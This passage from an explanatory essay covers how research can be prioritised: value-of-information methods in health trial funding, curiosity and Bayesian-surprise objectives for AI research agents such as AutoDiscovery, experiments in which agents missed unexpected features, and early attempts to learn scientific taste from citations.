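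A study that could not change the decision has an EVSI of zero, however much researchers might learn from it. If the trial were right only 54% of the time, doctors would still do slightly better, on average, by adopting the new treatment after an unfavorable result. They would adopt it whatever the trial found, so the trial would be worthless to them. The same would be true of an 80% accurate trial if they were already 90% sure that the new treatment was better.

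### From one patient to a research budget

A trial costs the same whether its result affects ten patients or a million, so the analyst multiplies the EVSI by the number of people whose treatment depends on the decision and subtracts the cost:

net value = N × EVSI − cost

Suppose that a unit of health is worth $1,000, that 2,000 patients a year need treatment, and that the decision will matter for ten years. The trial's benefit is then $1,120 for each of 20,000 patients, or $22.4 million. If the trial costs $10 million, its net value is $12.4 million and it is worth doing. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice* (Heath, Kunst and colleagues, 2019) says that a funder who wants to maximise economic efficiency should prioritise the study with the highest net value.

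Accounting for delay and incomplete uptake can reverse the answer. If the trial takes three years, its result comes too late for 6,000 of the patients and the benefit falls to about $15.7 million. If half of all doctors then ignore the result, the benefit falls to $7.8 million and the trial is no longer worth its cost. *Calculating Expected Value of Sample Information Adjusting for Imperfect Implementation* (2021) gives a method for including incomplete uptake in the calculation.

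A funder can also use the formula to choose the size of a study. *Expected value of sample information calculations for risk prediction model development* (2024) explains that a larger sample never lowers the EVSI of studies that help doctors predict patients' risks. As the sample grows, the EVSI approaches the EVPI. Costs rise with each patient, so beyond some size, adding another patient costs more than the extra information is worth.

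A study can have little value even when its result is very uncertain. In an illustration from *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research* (Woods, Schmitt and colleagues, 2020), probably between 4% and 19% of patients respond to a health programme. The programme does more good than harm to the health system unless fewer than 7% respond, so research would probably confirm the decision to run it. Even perfect knowledge of the response rate would save only 59 years of healthy life on average, and a funder should pay at most $17,800 for it.

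### Weeks of computing

The treatment example takes a few minutes by hand because it has only two possible truths. A realistic disease model has many uncertain inputs, and usually no formula gives the EVSI directly, so analysts traditionally estimate it by simulation. The analyst picks a possible truth, such as a particular rate of side effects, and generates the data that a trial might produce if it were correct. A computer then works out what doctors would believe after seeing those data, and runs the disease model thousands of times to find the treatment they would prefer. The analyst repeats this for thousands of other possible truths.

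Heath and colleagues tested this approach on models of chemotherapy side effects and chronic pain. It took 42 days of processor time for the first and 155 for the second. They did not attempt it on a third model, of bowel cancer screening. Four newer methods took between 90 seconds and 86 minutes on the first two models and gave similar answers. On the screening model they took between 7 minutes and 8 hours and mostly agreed with one another, though there was no result from the slower approach to check them against.

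One of the faster methods replaces the inner round of simulation with a regression. The analyst simulates one trial for each possible truth, reduces its data to a simple summary, and fits a curve that predicts each treatment's benefit from the summary. The curve gives the benefit doctors would expect from each treatment after any trial result. This works only if the summary keeps the relevant information. In the chronic pain model, using the ordinary average and variance of patients' scores as the summary gave the wrong EVSI.

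Researchers have since made the imaginary studies more realistic. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information for Observational Studies* (Benetti, Baio and Heath, 2026) covers studies that observe patients instead of assigning treatments at random. Such studies suffer from confounding, meaning that treated and untreated patients differ in ways that also affect their health. The method simulates a randomised trial, discards patients until, for example, the treated group is older than the untreated one, then applies the statistical correction a careful researcher would use. Even after correction, the observational data had a lower EVSI than randomised data, and the loss grew with the confounding. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information accounting for missing data* (2026) takes a similar approach to trials with missing data.

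### What health funders did with the numbers

Two British pilots in 2004 showed that analysts could complete value of information analyses in time to be useful. One was for the National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments to provide. Claxton, Eggington and colleagues (2004), in *A Pilot Study of Value of Information Analysis to Support Research Recommendations*, went back to six of NICE's recent appraisals and finished each analysis within four weeks. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) for the British population ranged from £2.8 million, for a new way of preparing cervical smears, to £865 million, for drugs that prevent further strokes. The results also showed which treatments a stroke trial should compare and which one it could leave out. NICE's research committee used the results to make its recommendations.

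The other pilot served the body that commissions trials for the National Health Service. In *A pilot study on the use of decision theory*, Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues estimated that each topic took about six weeks of a researcher's time. None of the topics the programme supplied met all the team's criteria for a suitable case, but the team still built a model for each. They recommended that everyone involved be clear early on about which decision the research would inform.

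It is harder to show that these estimates changed funding decisions. The most detailed evidence comes from SWOG, a publicly funded American network that runs cancer trials. A SWOG committee scores proposals from 1 (best) to 5, and the good ones then go to the National Cancer Institute. In *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018) estimated the EVSI of nine proposed trials in 2015 and 2016 and had the committee score each trial before and after seeing its estimate. The estimates ranged from a loss of $2.1 billion to a gain of about $16.5 billion.

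After seeing the estimates, the committee changed its score for eight of the nine proposals. Six scores moved in the direction of the estimate and two moved against it, but none of the changes reversed an approval or a rejection. The trial with by far the highest estimated value was for cancers whose original site doctors can't find. It had the worst score of the nine, 4.00, and that score didn't change. The committee's first choice was a bowel cancer trial with an estimated value of minus $1.1 billion, and it ended up tied for the best score.

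The evidence is limited to nine trials and one committee. Among the nine members who answered surveys both before and after the pilot, the importance they gave to economic value rose by one point on a seven-point scale, so the exercise may have influenced their thinking. Of the 12 members in the final survey, 42% wanted to include the estimates in the process and 17% were against it. Carlson and colleagues blame culture more than technique for the slow adoption. They report that British committees had also found such results interesting without letting them affect decisions. Culture is probably not the whole explanation, since the SWOG doctors found it hard to put a number on their uncertainty about a treatment, and the calculation requires that number.

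In 2020, Rothery, Strong and Koffijberg published guidance on calculating a study's value in advance, *Value of information analytical methods*, for a professional society of health economists. But funders did not routinely use such quantitative methods, Fleurence and Selby wrote in *A Step Closer to Better Research Prioritization*, a commentary on the society's reports. *Approaches to prioritising research for clinical trial networks*, a review of how funders and networks choose trials, found that more than two thirds relied on interpretive methods such as structured consensus, and only a small proportion on quantitative ones.

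The method may be more useful for deciding what to measure than for choosing between proposals. Woods and colleagues applied it to HIV self-testing programmes in Malawi. They estimated that a study of the programmes' costs, which researchers could finish within a year, would save 67,000 years of healthy life by leading to better decisions. Research on health outcomes would save 12,000, and only if the programmes went ahead at the same time. A medical reviewer might well have ranked the research on health outcomes first.

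An AI system could presumably do the six weeks of modelling much faster, and the simulations no longer take months. So an autonomous research system could run this analysis on every clinical trial it considered. It would still need a measure of benefit and a list of decisions.

### Where the measure of benefit comes from

The measure of benefit, which economists call a utility function, was simple in the treatment example because the numbers 4 and −5 were given. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, writes out a common version for health:

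B = λQ − C

Q is the health gained, C is the cost of the treatment, and λ is the amount of money that one unit of health is judged to be worth. Q is a need signal and C depends on market prices, so the formula depends on the signals that might disappear.

If prices came to reflect mainly the wishes of people who own compute, C would no longer measure what ordinary people give up when a health service buys a drug. If nearly everyone were healthy, Q would be small for almost any treatment. If the new treatment could help by only 0.04 units or harm by 0.05, the benefit of the trial for 20,000 patients would fall from $22.4 million to $224,000, and a $10 million trial would not be worth running. AI might make trials much cheaper, but the system would then rank studies by tiny differences in health that hardly anyone cared about.

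In the SWOG pilot, the estimated value of a trial depended heavily on what the researchers counted as a benefit. A trial's value, before subtracting the cost of running it, should never be negative, because doctors can ignore the result. Yet five of the nine trials had negative estimates, mostly because of high drug prices. Presumably the researchers assumed that doctors would prescribe any drug that worked, even when it cost more than the limit of $150,000 per year of healthy life gained. Investigators complained that this punished them for prices they didn't set. Carlson and colleagues then made a second set of estimates, using the same evidence about the drugs but leaving out treatment costs, and all nine trials had a positive value.

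Investigators who studied rare cancers objected too, because multiplying by the number of patients disadvantaged their trials. The researchers responded by also reporting values per patient. Both figures were correct, and the mathematics can't settle which one to use. A committee that cares about total health should use the total, while one that wants to give each patient an equal chance might prefer the value per patient. Karl Claxton, who led both British pilots, told an American funder much the same in his slides *Value of information analysis*: "No analysis can ever capture all aspects of value."

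### Decisions nobody can list

A drug trial can affect only a short list of decisions, because doctors will either prescribe the drug or not. Such a list is hard to write for the Riemann hypothesis. Most mathematicians believed it without a proof, and many had published theorems that assumed it. Learning for certain that it was true would have changed very little of what they did, so on a narrow reading its expected value of perfect information (EVPI) was close to zero. Tao wanted a proof because it might require new mathematics. To count that benefit, an analyst would have to list the later problems the new mathematics could help solve, which nobody could do without knowing what that mathematics was.

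Basic research in general has this problem, as the laser's unforeseen uses showed. If a funder ranked drug trials and basic physics by the decisions that people could already name, the trials would win nearly every time, regardless of what either was worth. Woods and colleagues avoid this by applying their method to research that informs health spending in the near term and treating basic science as a separate part of the budget. That is sensible, but funders then need another way to decide how large that part should be and what goes into it.

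### Giving a value to the steps in between

Defenders of the method could reply that basic research serves decisions indirectly, through later research, so an analyst can value it by working backwards. Suppose a study of a parasite's metabolism has a 10% chance of making the drug trial above possible, and nothing else would make it possible. The trial has a net value of $12.4 million, so the study is worth $1.24 million through this route, and other routes would add to the total.

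The errors multiply with each added step. If a result is four uncertain steps from its first use, and each step's chance of success might be anything from 0.1 to 0.3, the chance that all four succeed is between 0.0001 and 0.0081. The high estimate is 81 times the low one, too wide a range to help a funder choose between two lines of basic research.

A funder could stop the chain early and give a fixed value to an intermediate result, such as a more sensitive instrument or the structure of a protein. Weinberg did this informally when he asked which other fields needed an answer. This makes the arithmetic manageable, but someone has to choose the fixed values. Without demand or need signals, they would have to rely on scientific judgment, which the calculation was supposed to improve on.

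### Knowledge kept in reserve

Another reply is that knowledge has option value, because people can keep a result until a decision comes up that it helps with. If w₁ is the chance that the first possible decision ever arises, w₂ the chance for the second, and so on, the total value of a study is

w₁ × EVSI₁ + w₂ × EVSI₂ + …

No term in this sum can be negative as long as people are free to ignore the result. An analyst who lists only the known decisions therefore gets a lower bound on the value of a basic study, so a low EVSI does not prove that basic research is worthless.

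Option value is much less useful for choosing what to study. Every possible study has some, even a count of the pebbles on a beach. To rank studies, an analyst needs the chances w, which nobody knows. Stored knowledge also helps only if people can find and understand it when they need it.

Fast research weakens the argument further. If AI agents can settle a mathematical question in days, as they did with Navier–Stokes, people can often wait until they need the answer. Most of the option value of early work then comes from studies that nobody can speed up, such as a five-year trial, and from results that would reveal a decision people didn't know they had.

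### Rankings that hold for many measures of benefit

The most promising reply is to look for rankings of studies that hold under many measures of benefit, and sometimes under all of them, instead of trying to find the right measure. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains a result that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. One study is at least as good as another for every possible decision-maker exactly when someone could reproduce the second study's results by adding random noise to the first's.

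Take a test that is right 80% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time, both about the same yes-or-no question. Someone with the 80% test could reverse a third of its results at random, and would then have a test that is right 60% of the time. So the 80% test is at least as good for any purpose, and a research system could prefer it without knowing what the answer was for. (It would still have to ask whether the better test was worth a higher price.)

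Many pairs of studies can't be ranked this way. Suppose that, in the treatment example, trial A always recognises a better treatment but also approves 40% of worse ones, while trial B never approves a worse treatment but misses 40% of better ones. Adding noise to either trial's results can't reproduce the other's. If the possible harm is h units instead of 5, doctors who follow trial A can expect 2.4 − 0.16h units per patient, and those who follow trial B can expect 1.44. These are equal when h is 6, so trial A is better if the harm is smaller and trial B if it is larger. Doctors who disagree about whether the harm is 3 or 5 can still agree on trial A. If some of them think it is 8, they know they need to settle whether it is above or below 6.

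Iskandar does the same for disagreement about probabilities. If one review of the evidence puts the chance that the new treatment is better at 0.5 and another puts it at 0.7, the EVPI is 2.0 according to the first and 1.5 according to the second. It is higher, about 2.2, at the probability in between where doctors are indifferent between the treatments. If even the lowest EVPI in the range exceeds the cost of the research, both reviews support going ahead. Iskandar warns that a cautious person who judges every option by its worst case may value the information more than any single probability between 0.5 and 0.7 would justify.

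These methods could help an autonomous research system a good deal when it is choosing between designs for a study, or finding out which disagreements about value affect a ranking. They help much less in choosing between subjects. Blackwell's theorem compares studies of the same unknown, so it cannot rank work on the parasite against work on the primes. Someone who cares only about health would put the parasite first and someone who cares only about mathematics would put the primes first, so a range of measures that includes both views gives no ranking.

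Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, started from a similar difficulty, that scientists seldom have a clear idea of what their results will be worth. He suggested choosing the experiment with the highest information gain, meaning the expected reduction in uncertainty, regardless of the subject's importance. But he showed that this rule also has a utility function. In Kamatsuka and Yoshida's version, information gain is the expected value of sample information (EVSI) for someone who decides only what probabilities to report and is rewarded only for their accuracy.

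## Can a machine choose its questions by curiosity?

Bernardo's rule ranks experiments by how much someone would learn from them, so it needs no buyers, patients or list of decisions. Computer scientists have given learning machines several similar objectives, called curiosity or intrinsic motivation. The machine calculates its reward from its own predictions or from its record of what it has already tried. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* calls an activity intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on how pieces of information compare with one another, regardless of their meaning. A research system with such a reward could keep choosing questions without any demand or need signals. But because the reward doesn't depend on meaning, the system might pursue questions nobody has reason to care about.

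### Four ways to measure interest

Information gain is the oldest of these objectives. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed it in 1956 for experiments meant "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Statisticians now use it widely, including to design experiments, according to Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*. For a yes-or-no question, uncertainty in bits is

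H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the answer is yes. H is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. In the earlier treatment example, the new treatment had a 60% chance of being better, so the uncertainty was 0.97 bits. A trial that is right 80% of the time would reduce this to 0.70 bits on average, which makes its information gain about 0.27 bits.

The trial's information gain would still be 0.27 bits if the question were whether patients prefer blue packaging to green. Multiplying every benefit and harm in the example by 1,000 would raise the trial's expected value of sample information (EVSI) from 1.12 units per patient to 1,120 but leave its information gain unchanged. Information gain can also be positive for studies that can't change a decision. Doctors who were already 90% sure that the new treatment was better would gain about 0.10 bits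 from the trial, even though it was worthless to them.

In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a simpler reward, prediction error. The machine predicts what it will observe next and earns more the further off it was, so it seeks out whatever it predicts badly. He soon proposed rewarding learning progress instead:

learning progress = earlier error − later error

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both ideas to his work of that year, and credits Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer with developing learning progress further. *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* describes Oudeyer and Kaplan's scheme, in which a robot can earn a reward in proportion to how much its predictions improve.

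Measuring novelty requires no predictions. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search rewards a candidate, which might be a robot's way of walking or a scientific hypothesis, for differing from earlier candidates. A common measure of novelty is the candidate's average distance from the most similar earlier ones.

### The noisy television

Suppose a machine is rewarded for prediction error as it explores a building, and it comes across a television that shows a random picture every second. It can never predict the next picture, so its reward stays high for as long as it watches, and it has no reason to leave. The invented numbers below show the machine's error rate over five sessions with the television and with a pattern it can learn.

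| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pictures | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Learnable pattern | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 5% |

From the second session on, a machine rewarded for prediction error prefers the random pictures. A machine rewarded for learning progress prefers the pattern, where it improves by 20 points, then 15, then 10. When the improvement stops, it has mastered what it can and should look for something else. Rewarding information gain also keeps the machine from getting stuck on the random pictures, because once it knows they are random, another one teaches it nothing about how the television works. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) explains that watching them adds no value of information, but the prediction error never falls. The same paper describes a reward that could ignore a screen flipping between a few pictures but still hold a machine forever in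 front of one that keeps showing new ones, a weakness that novelty rewards share.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put such a television in a simulated maze. It drastically slowed agents that sought prediction error, although some eventually learned to reach the goal consistently. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) instead used a grid with 450 predictable cells and 450 random ones. After 35,000 steps, agents given Schmidhuber's first reward had an average error of 7.1 on the predictable cells, no lower than the lowest possible error on pure noise. Agents given his second reward had an average error of 2.9 on the same cells.

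Without the television, agents rewarded only for prediction error had learned to play many Atari games. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* plausibly suggests that this worked because game designers guide players through a curriculum, so new sights tend to come with progress. Nature has no such curriculum, and much of what a scientist could measure is unpredictable and uninteresting, such as the exact moment when a particular atom decays. An agent in a laboratory could even raise its prediction error on purpose by using a dirty instrument. A subject that isn't random can also stay unpredictable because the learner's model is too simple or because the learner can't see enough of what is going on.

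Learning progress should avoid all this, but it is hard to measure. If each session contains only 20 predictions, the error rate on a fair coin will typically stray about 11 points from 50% by luck, enough to hide slow learning or be mistaken for it. The measure can also make a machine give up too early, because someone who spends years on a hard theorem before anything works has an error record that looks like the television's. A machine can also make real progress on something pointless, such as memorising a telephone directory.

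### How AutoDiscovery looks for surprises

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) puts a curiosity objective into a system that analyses real data. The user supplies a dataset, such as records of brain donors or freshwater fish, but no question. Language models propose an experiment and a hypothesis, write code to test it, fix mistakes and interpret the output. The reward comes from Bayesian surprise, the distance between an observer's beliefs (here, a language model's) before and after seeing a result. Information gain is the expected value of Bayesian surprise over the results the observer thinks possible.

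To measure the model's beliefs, the system asks it repeatedly whether the hypothesis is true, at a setting that lets its answers vary. It then turns the answers into a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 that describes uncertainty about a probability. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b) and gets narrower as a and b grow. The system starts from Beta(1, 1), which is flat, and adds 1 to a for each "true" answer and 1 to b for each "false" one. It then shows the model the experimental result, asks again the same number of times and adds the new answers to the old ones:

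before: Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)

after: Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + (n − k₁) + (n − k₂))

Here n is the number of times the system asks in each round, and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of "true" answers before and after the result.

Suppose that n is 10 and that the model answers "true" twice before the experiment and nine times after it. Its belief moves from Beta(3, 9) to Beta(12, 10), and the mean from 0.25 to 0.55. The mean doesn't reach 0.9 because the eight earlier "false" answers still count. The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two curves:

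surprise = ∫ p₂(θ) ln [ p₂(θ) / p₁(θ) ] dθ

where p₁ is the curve before, p₂ is the curve after, and θ is the probability that the data support the hypothesis. In this case it comes to about 2.43 nats. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

However large the distance, a hypothesis counts as surprising only if the mean also reaches or crosses 0.5, so that the model no longer rates the same answer as more likely. This happens in the example. If the model had answered "true" only seven times after the result, the mean would have risen to 0.45 and the surprise would have been about 1.28 nats, but the hypothesis would not have counted as surprising. The search records only a 1 or a 0, not the size of the surprise.

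The hypotheses form a tree. To extend a branch, the model reads the experiments and results along it and proposes a new hypothesis. The system decides which branch to extend by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs also use. Each branch gets the score

s/N + C √(2 ln M / N)

where s is the number of surprises in the branch, N is the number of visits to it, M is the number of visits to its parent, and C sets how much the search favors branches it has hardly tried. Suppose that C is 1, that one branch has produced 8 surprises in 20 visits, and that its neighbour has produced 1 in 5. The busier branch scores 0.40 + 0.57 = 0.97 and its neighbour 0.20 + 1.13 = 1.33, so the search tries the neighbour next. With C at zero, it would have stayed with the branch that had done best so far.

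### How well it worked

Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioral science, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5–29% more hypotheses that surprised the model than rival search methods did, and came first on 17 of the datasets. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, a model that reasons at greater length, the advantage over greedy search (the version with C at zero) disappeared. They suspect that reasoning models propose fewer duplicates, which would leave less room for a careful search to improve the results.

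Surprising a language model is of little use if people already knew the answer, so the team also collected human ratings. People with advanced scientific or technical degrees rated 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets, with three raters for each hypothesis. They found 67% of the hypotheses surprising when the search was rewarded for Bayesian surprise, compared with 11% when the reward was the model's direct judgment of whether a hypothesis was surprising, 15% when it was the model's judgment of interest, and 21% when it was the model's judgment of usefulness. The paper describes the raters as domain experts, which seems generous because they came from an online recruitment platform, rated their own familiarity with each dataset, and typically spent 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses.

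The same raters also scored how interesting and how useful the hypotheses were, from 0 to 1. The choice of reward hardly affected these scores. Average interest was between 0.73 and 0.76 for all four rewards, and average usefulness was between 0.78 and 0.80. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. The ratings could equally mean that searching for surprise made the findings more surprising but no more worthwhile.

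In February 2026 the team published changes to the method, including several to how it measures belief. A model with a moderately strong belief in a claim tends to answer "true" nearly every time, so yes-or-no answers made its beliefs look more extreme than they were. The new version offers five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and lets the model decline to comment. The team also explained why the system does the Beta arithmetic itself instead of relying on the model to update its belief. GPT-4o started with a belief of 0.96 that health strongly predicts lifespan. After it read 25 facts in favor and 25 against, its belief fell to 0.51, as if it had no prior belief. Combining the old answers with the new ones gave 0.74. The search reward, previously 1 or 0, is now the size of the change in mean belief.

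Even with these changes, AutoDiscovery had a larger fault. It measured the model's prior belief in each hypothesis as if the search had found nothing so far. After discovering that income predicts body weight among women, it could collect a second reward for finding the same pattern among women over 40. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, measured how often this happens. In runs of 200 hypotheses, the original method counted 85.1 surprises on average. When the researchers showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its belief, the count fell by 31.8, or about 37.5%. This net fall combines the loss of 53.5% of the original surprises with the appearance of new ones equal to 16% of the original count. Human experts found the problem on a smaller scale, judging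 that earlier findings were already relevant to 13 of 44 surprises in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

Correcting the reward alone did not improve the search. The number of lasting surprises rose only when the system also discarded hypotheses that earlier findings had largely answered, removed near-duplicates, and preferred hypotheses unlike those it had already tested, which is a form of novelty. Together these changes produced 30.6% more lasting surprises, about 41 extra in a run of 500. The researchers acknowledge that the system may therefore skip claims that deserve a second look when better or conflicting evidence appears. Scientists repeat experiments partly to confirm what they already believe, but a reward for surprise gives almost no credit for confirmation.

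A wrong result is also more likely than a right one to be surprising. Suppose that a model's initial beliefs are correct for 450 of 500 hypotheses, and that 2% of the analyses contain an error that reverses the result. The search would then find 49 real surprises and 9 false ones, so about 16% of its surprises would be mistakes. The 2% is roughly the error rate that AutoDiscovery's own annotators found when they checked whether the code for 175 experiments did what the plan required. Models aren't yet good at catching such mistakes. *InquiTree* (2026) planted plausible but false results in simulated investigations, and many models did about as well as chance at spotting them.

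Ai2, the Seattle research institute that helped develop AutoDiscovery, has tried it with cancer researchers. Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026) reports that some of AutoDiscovery's hypotheses scored as surprising but made little biological or medical sense without an expert to put them in context. The system became much more useful once the researchers brought in their own knowledge, so in practice people judged importance, which the reward did not measure.

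### A peak that nobody measured

Unlike an agent given a finished dataset, an agent that runs its own experiments has to decide where to look for surprises. In late 2026, Hu Cang, a biologist at the University of California, Irvine, tested how well Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol do this by asking them to find the equation behind a simulated system with three inputs (*Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, 2026). The output fell smoothly as one input rose, except for a narrow peak covering 7% of that input's range. The peak was up to 31 times as high as the measurement noise, so an agent that measured there could hardly miss it, but the four starting measurements all lay outside it. Each agent then had 12 rounds in which to propose equations and choose two more conditions to measure.

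A program that picked points at random would have sampled the peak region in 82% of trials. Sonnet sampled it in 19 of 32 trials (59%) and found the right equation in 7. GPT-6.1-Sol sampled it once and never found the equation. A simple program that always measured the middle of the widest gap sampled the region every time, though it had the advantage of being told which input mattered.

The agents missed the peak because their candidate equations agreed in the gap where it lay. A standard way to choose an experiment is to measure where the leading explanations differ most, which approximates maximising information gain over those explanations. But if three smooth curves all predict the same value in the gap, a measurement there can't show which of them is right, so its calculated information gain is close to zero. None of the three includes a peak, because the scoring rule penalised extra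 parameters that no measurement yet required. GPT-6.1-Sol followed the standard strategy more closely than Sonnet and did worse. It typically chose points where the disagreement was 92% of its maximum, against 48% for Sonnet, and spent most of its budget near one end of the range, separating curves that differed by less than the noise in a single measurement.

Information gain itself has this weakness, not only the two models. The calculation covers only the hypotheses on the list, and a discovery is often one that nobody had listed. Bayesian surprise has a similar limit, since it can be measured only on results the system has collected.

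The agents reasoned well once they had enough measurements of the peak. In a larger set of 64 trials, Sonnet found the equation in all 10 where it measured at least three positions inside the peak, in 1 of the 5 where it measured two, and in none of the 17 where it measured one. Both agents also hindered their search by choosing whole numbers for about four-fifths of their measurements, and neither ever measured inside a peak that lay between two whole numbers.

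Cang suggested spreading early experiments across the widest gaps and then concentrating on whatever looks odd, but did not test this. The gap-filling program shows that the first step works when only one input is relevant, but it would be much harder with many. Random sampling would need about 350 billion measurements, on average, to hit a feature confined to 7% of the range of each of ten inputs, so a real laboratory would need some reason to look in one gap before another. The agents in these trials also had no tools and could not run code, so they may have performed worse than a full research system would.

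Other late-2026 work found the same tendency to settle too early. In *EurekaBench* (2026), experts read the experiment logs of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on problems in neuroscience and plasma physics and identified four failures, one of which was stopping at an observation without exploring further. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) required 48 hours of exploration before an agent could start writing its paper, unless a second agent judged that the first had explored enough, because agents in trial runs had committed to an approach too quickly. The agents still committed to unpromising approaches too soon.

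### Attempts to widen the search

Perhaps most research agents have no curiosity objective. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) that producing varied ideas is different from choosing an experiment for what it is likely to teach. They propose behavioral tests. A curious agent should predict the result of an action before taking it, and its predictions should improve because of what it observes. When two actions serve its task equally well, it should prefer the more informative one. It should also keep what it has learned after losing the text of its earlier work. They add that fully open-ended curiosity requires the agent to choose for itself what to investigate. They think AutoDiscovery comes closest to this, but note that people still supply its datasets.

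One attempted remedy is to have an agent write down what it doesn't know. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave agents a record of their hypotheses, the evidence for and against each, and the directions they had not yet explored. On a test that involves working out altered laws of physics, accuracy with one small model rose from 46.6% to 60.9%. The record helped the agents reason about what they had seen much more than it helped them decide where to look. Failures to give up a refuted belief fell from 15.7% of runs to 9.5%, while failures to explore widely enough fell only from 16.9% to 14.8% (from 41 runs to 36, out of 243).

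*Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha, 2026) reports better results when a separate model reviews all the findings so far. Its system, DiscoPER, receives ecological data with no question attached. It proposes a hypothesis, writes a statistical test, and accepts the claim only if it also holds in data set aside for testing. After every five hypotheses, the reviewing model reads the accepted and rejected claims and suggests where to go next. In one run it found that hemisphere affected every seasonal claim and recommended analysing the hemispheres separately. On a dataset of 800 wildlife observations, DiscoPER recovered 8 of 9 patterns from the ecological literature, compared with 7 without the reviews. With 50,000 observations it recovered 8 of 12, compared with 6. The reviews also reduced the share of hypotheses that were simple comparisons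 of the form "X is higher than Y" from 92% to 69%.

The check against fresh data matters because a system that tests 500 false hypotheses at the usual 5% threshold will find about 25 "significant" results by chance. The DiscoPER paper also describes a test on a copy of the data in which five well-known ecological patterns were reversed, so fungi, for example, no longer peaked in autumn. The model still proposed hypotheses from memory, but the check rejected those that the altered data did not support.

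*Searching for What Matters* (2026) describes a more mechanical system, HypAgent. After each discovery, HypAgent subtracts the part of the outcome that the discovery explains and searches what is left, so that one strong effect doesn't keep dominating the search. This resembles learning progress, because a pattern no longer counts once the system has explained it. The researchers tested HypAgent on simulated datasets in which they had hidden 351 relationships. On a combined measure of how many relationships a system found and how many of its claims were right, HypAgent scored 0.49 out of 1 and the best competing system scored 0.35. But a person has to choose the outcome first, such as customers leaving or patients falling ill, and that choice already involves a judgment about what matters.

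All three remedies helped the agents find more of what was there. None was designed to distinguish important patterns from trivial ones, and the tests couldn't have shown whether any of them did, because the experimenters had chosen the right answers beforehand.

### Does surprise track importance?

The best evidence that surprising research tends to have more impact comes from *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023), which analysed tens of millions of papers and patents. Shi and Evans built a model to predict which keywords would appear together and which journals a paper would cite together, and counted a work as surprising if its combination was unlikely under the model. Surprising works were more likely to be among the most cited 10%. AutoDiscovery's developers cite this result as a reason for choosing surprise as the system's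 reward.

The two kinds of surprise are different, though. Shi and Evans measured how unusual a combination of topics was compared with what scientists had been publishing, so a paper could count as surprising for combining fields that rarely meet, even if it reported the result its authors expected. AutoDiscovery measures how much one result changes one model's belief in one statement. A finding about a single dataset of fish can change that belief without combining fields.

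Published papers have also been selected by experts. Researchers thought each surprising combination in Shi and Evans' data was worth months of work, and in most cases reviewers agreed. The correlation is therefore evidence about surprise among ideas that experts already took seriously. It is much weaker evidence about surprise among everything a machine could propose, where most unusual combinations are probably unusual for good reason. A system that searched for surprise directly would tend to find combinations that researchers and reviewers would have rejected, and the cancer researchers seem to have run into this problem.

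Researchers don't seem to be drawn to distant combinations in advance, either. In *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, 100 research group leaders rated ideas for collaborations, and their ratings tended to be lower when the two researchers' fields were further apart. Distant combinations might be less interesting, or the leaders might have preferred ideas close to their own work because each was rating a project that would involve them. The study could not separate these explanations. If the second is right, the leaders may have given low ratings to some of the ideas that Shi and Evans would expect to do well.

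Citations are as imperfect a measure of importance here as they were for grants, but by that measure, surprise has some value in comparing ideas that have already passed an expert filter. Surprise is a poor guide to which subjects deserve study. It is the same 0.27 bits whether the subject is a drug or its packaging, and AutoDiscovery's raters found its discoveries no more useful than those from searches that ignored Bayesian surprise. A funder could reasonably use surprise to guide a machine's search of a dataset about the parasitic infection, where almost any real discovery might help someone, but would need another reason to collect that dataset in the first place.

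## Can a machine learn scientific judgement from researchers?

Experienced researchers often have a reason to choose one research direction over another, even when they can't turn it into a formula. Scientific taste is the ability to judge which questions or proposals are worth pursuing before the results are known. A machine might be able to learn it from the many examples available. Most citations record that somebody found a paper worth mentioning, and experts can provide more examples by saying which of two proposals they prefer.

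### Training a judge on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues made the largest attempt of this kind in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026). They define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it is expected to receive in the future, and good judgment as picking the higher-impact paper from a pair. In practice, they had to use existing citation counts. From 2.1 million papers released up to 2024, they made 720,341 pairs in which one paper had clearly more citations than the other. They paired papers from the same field and about the same time, because older papers and papers in large fields collect more citations regardless of merit.

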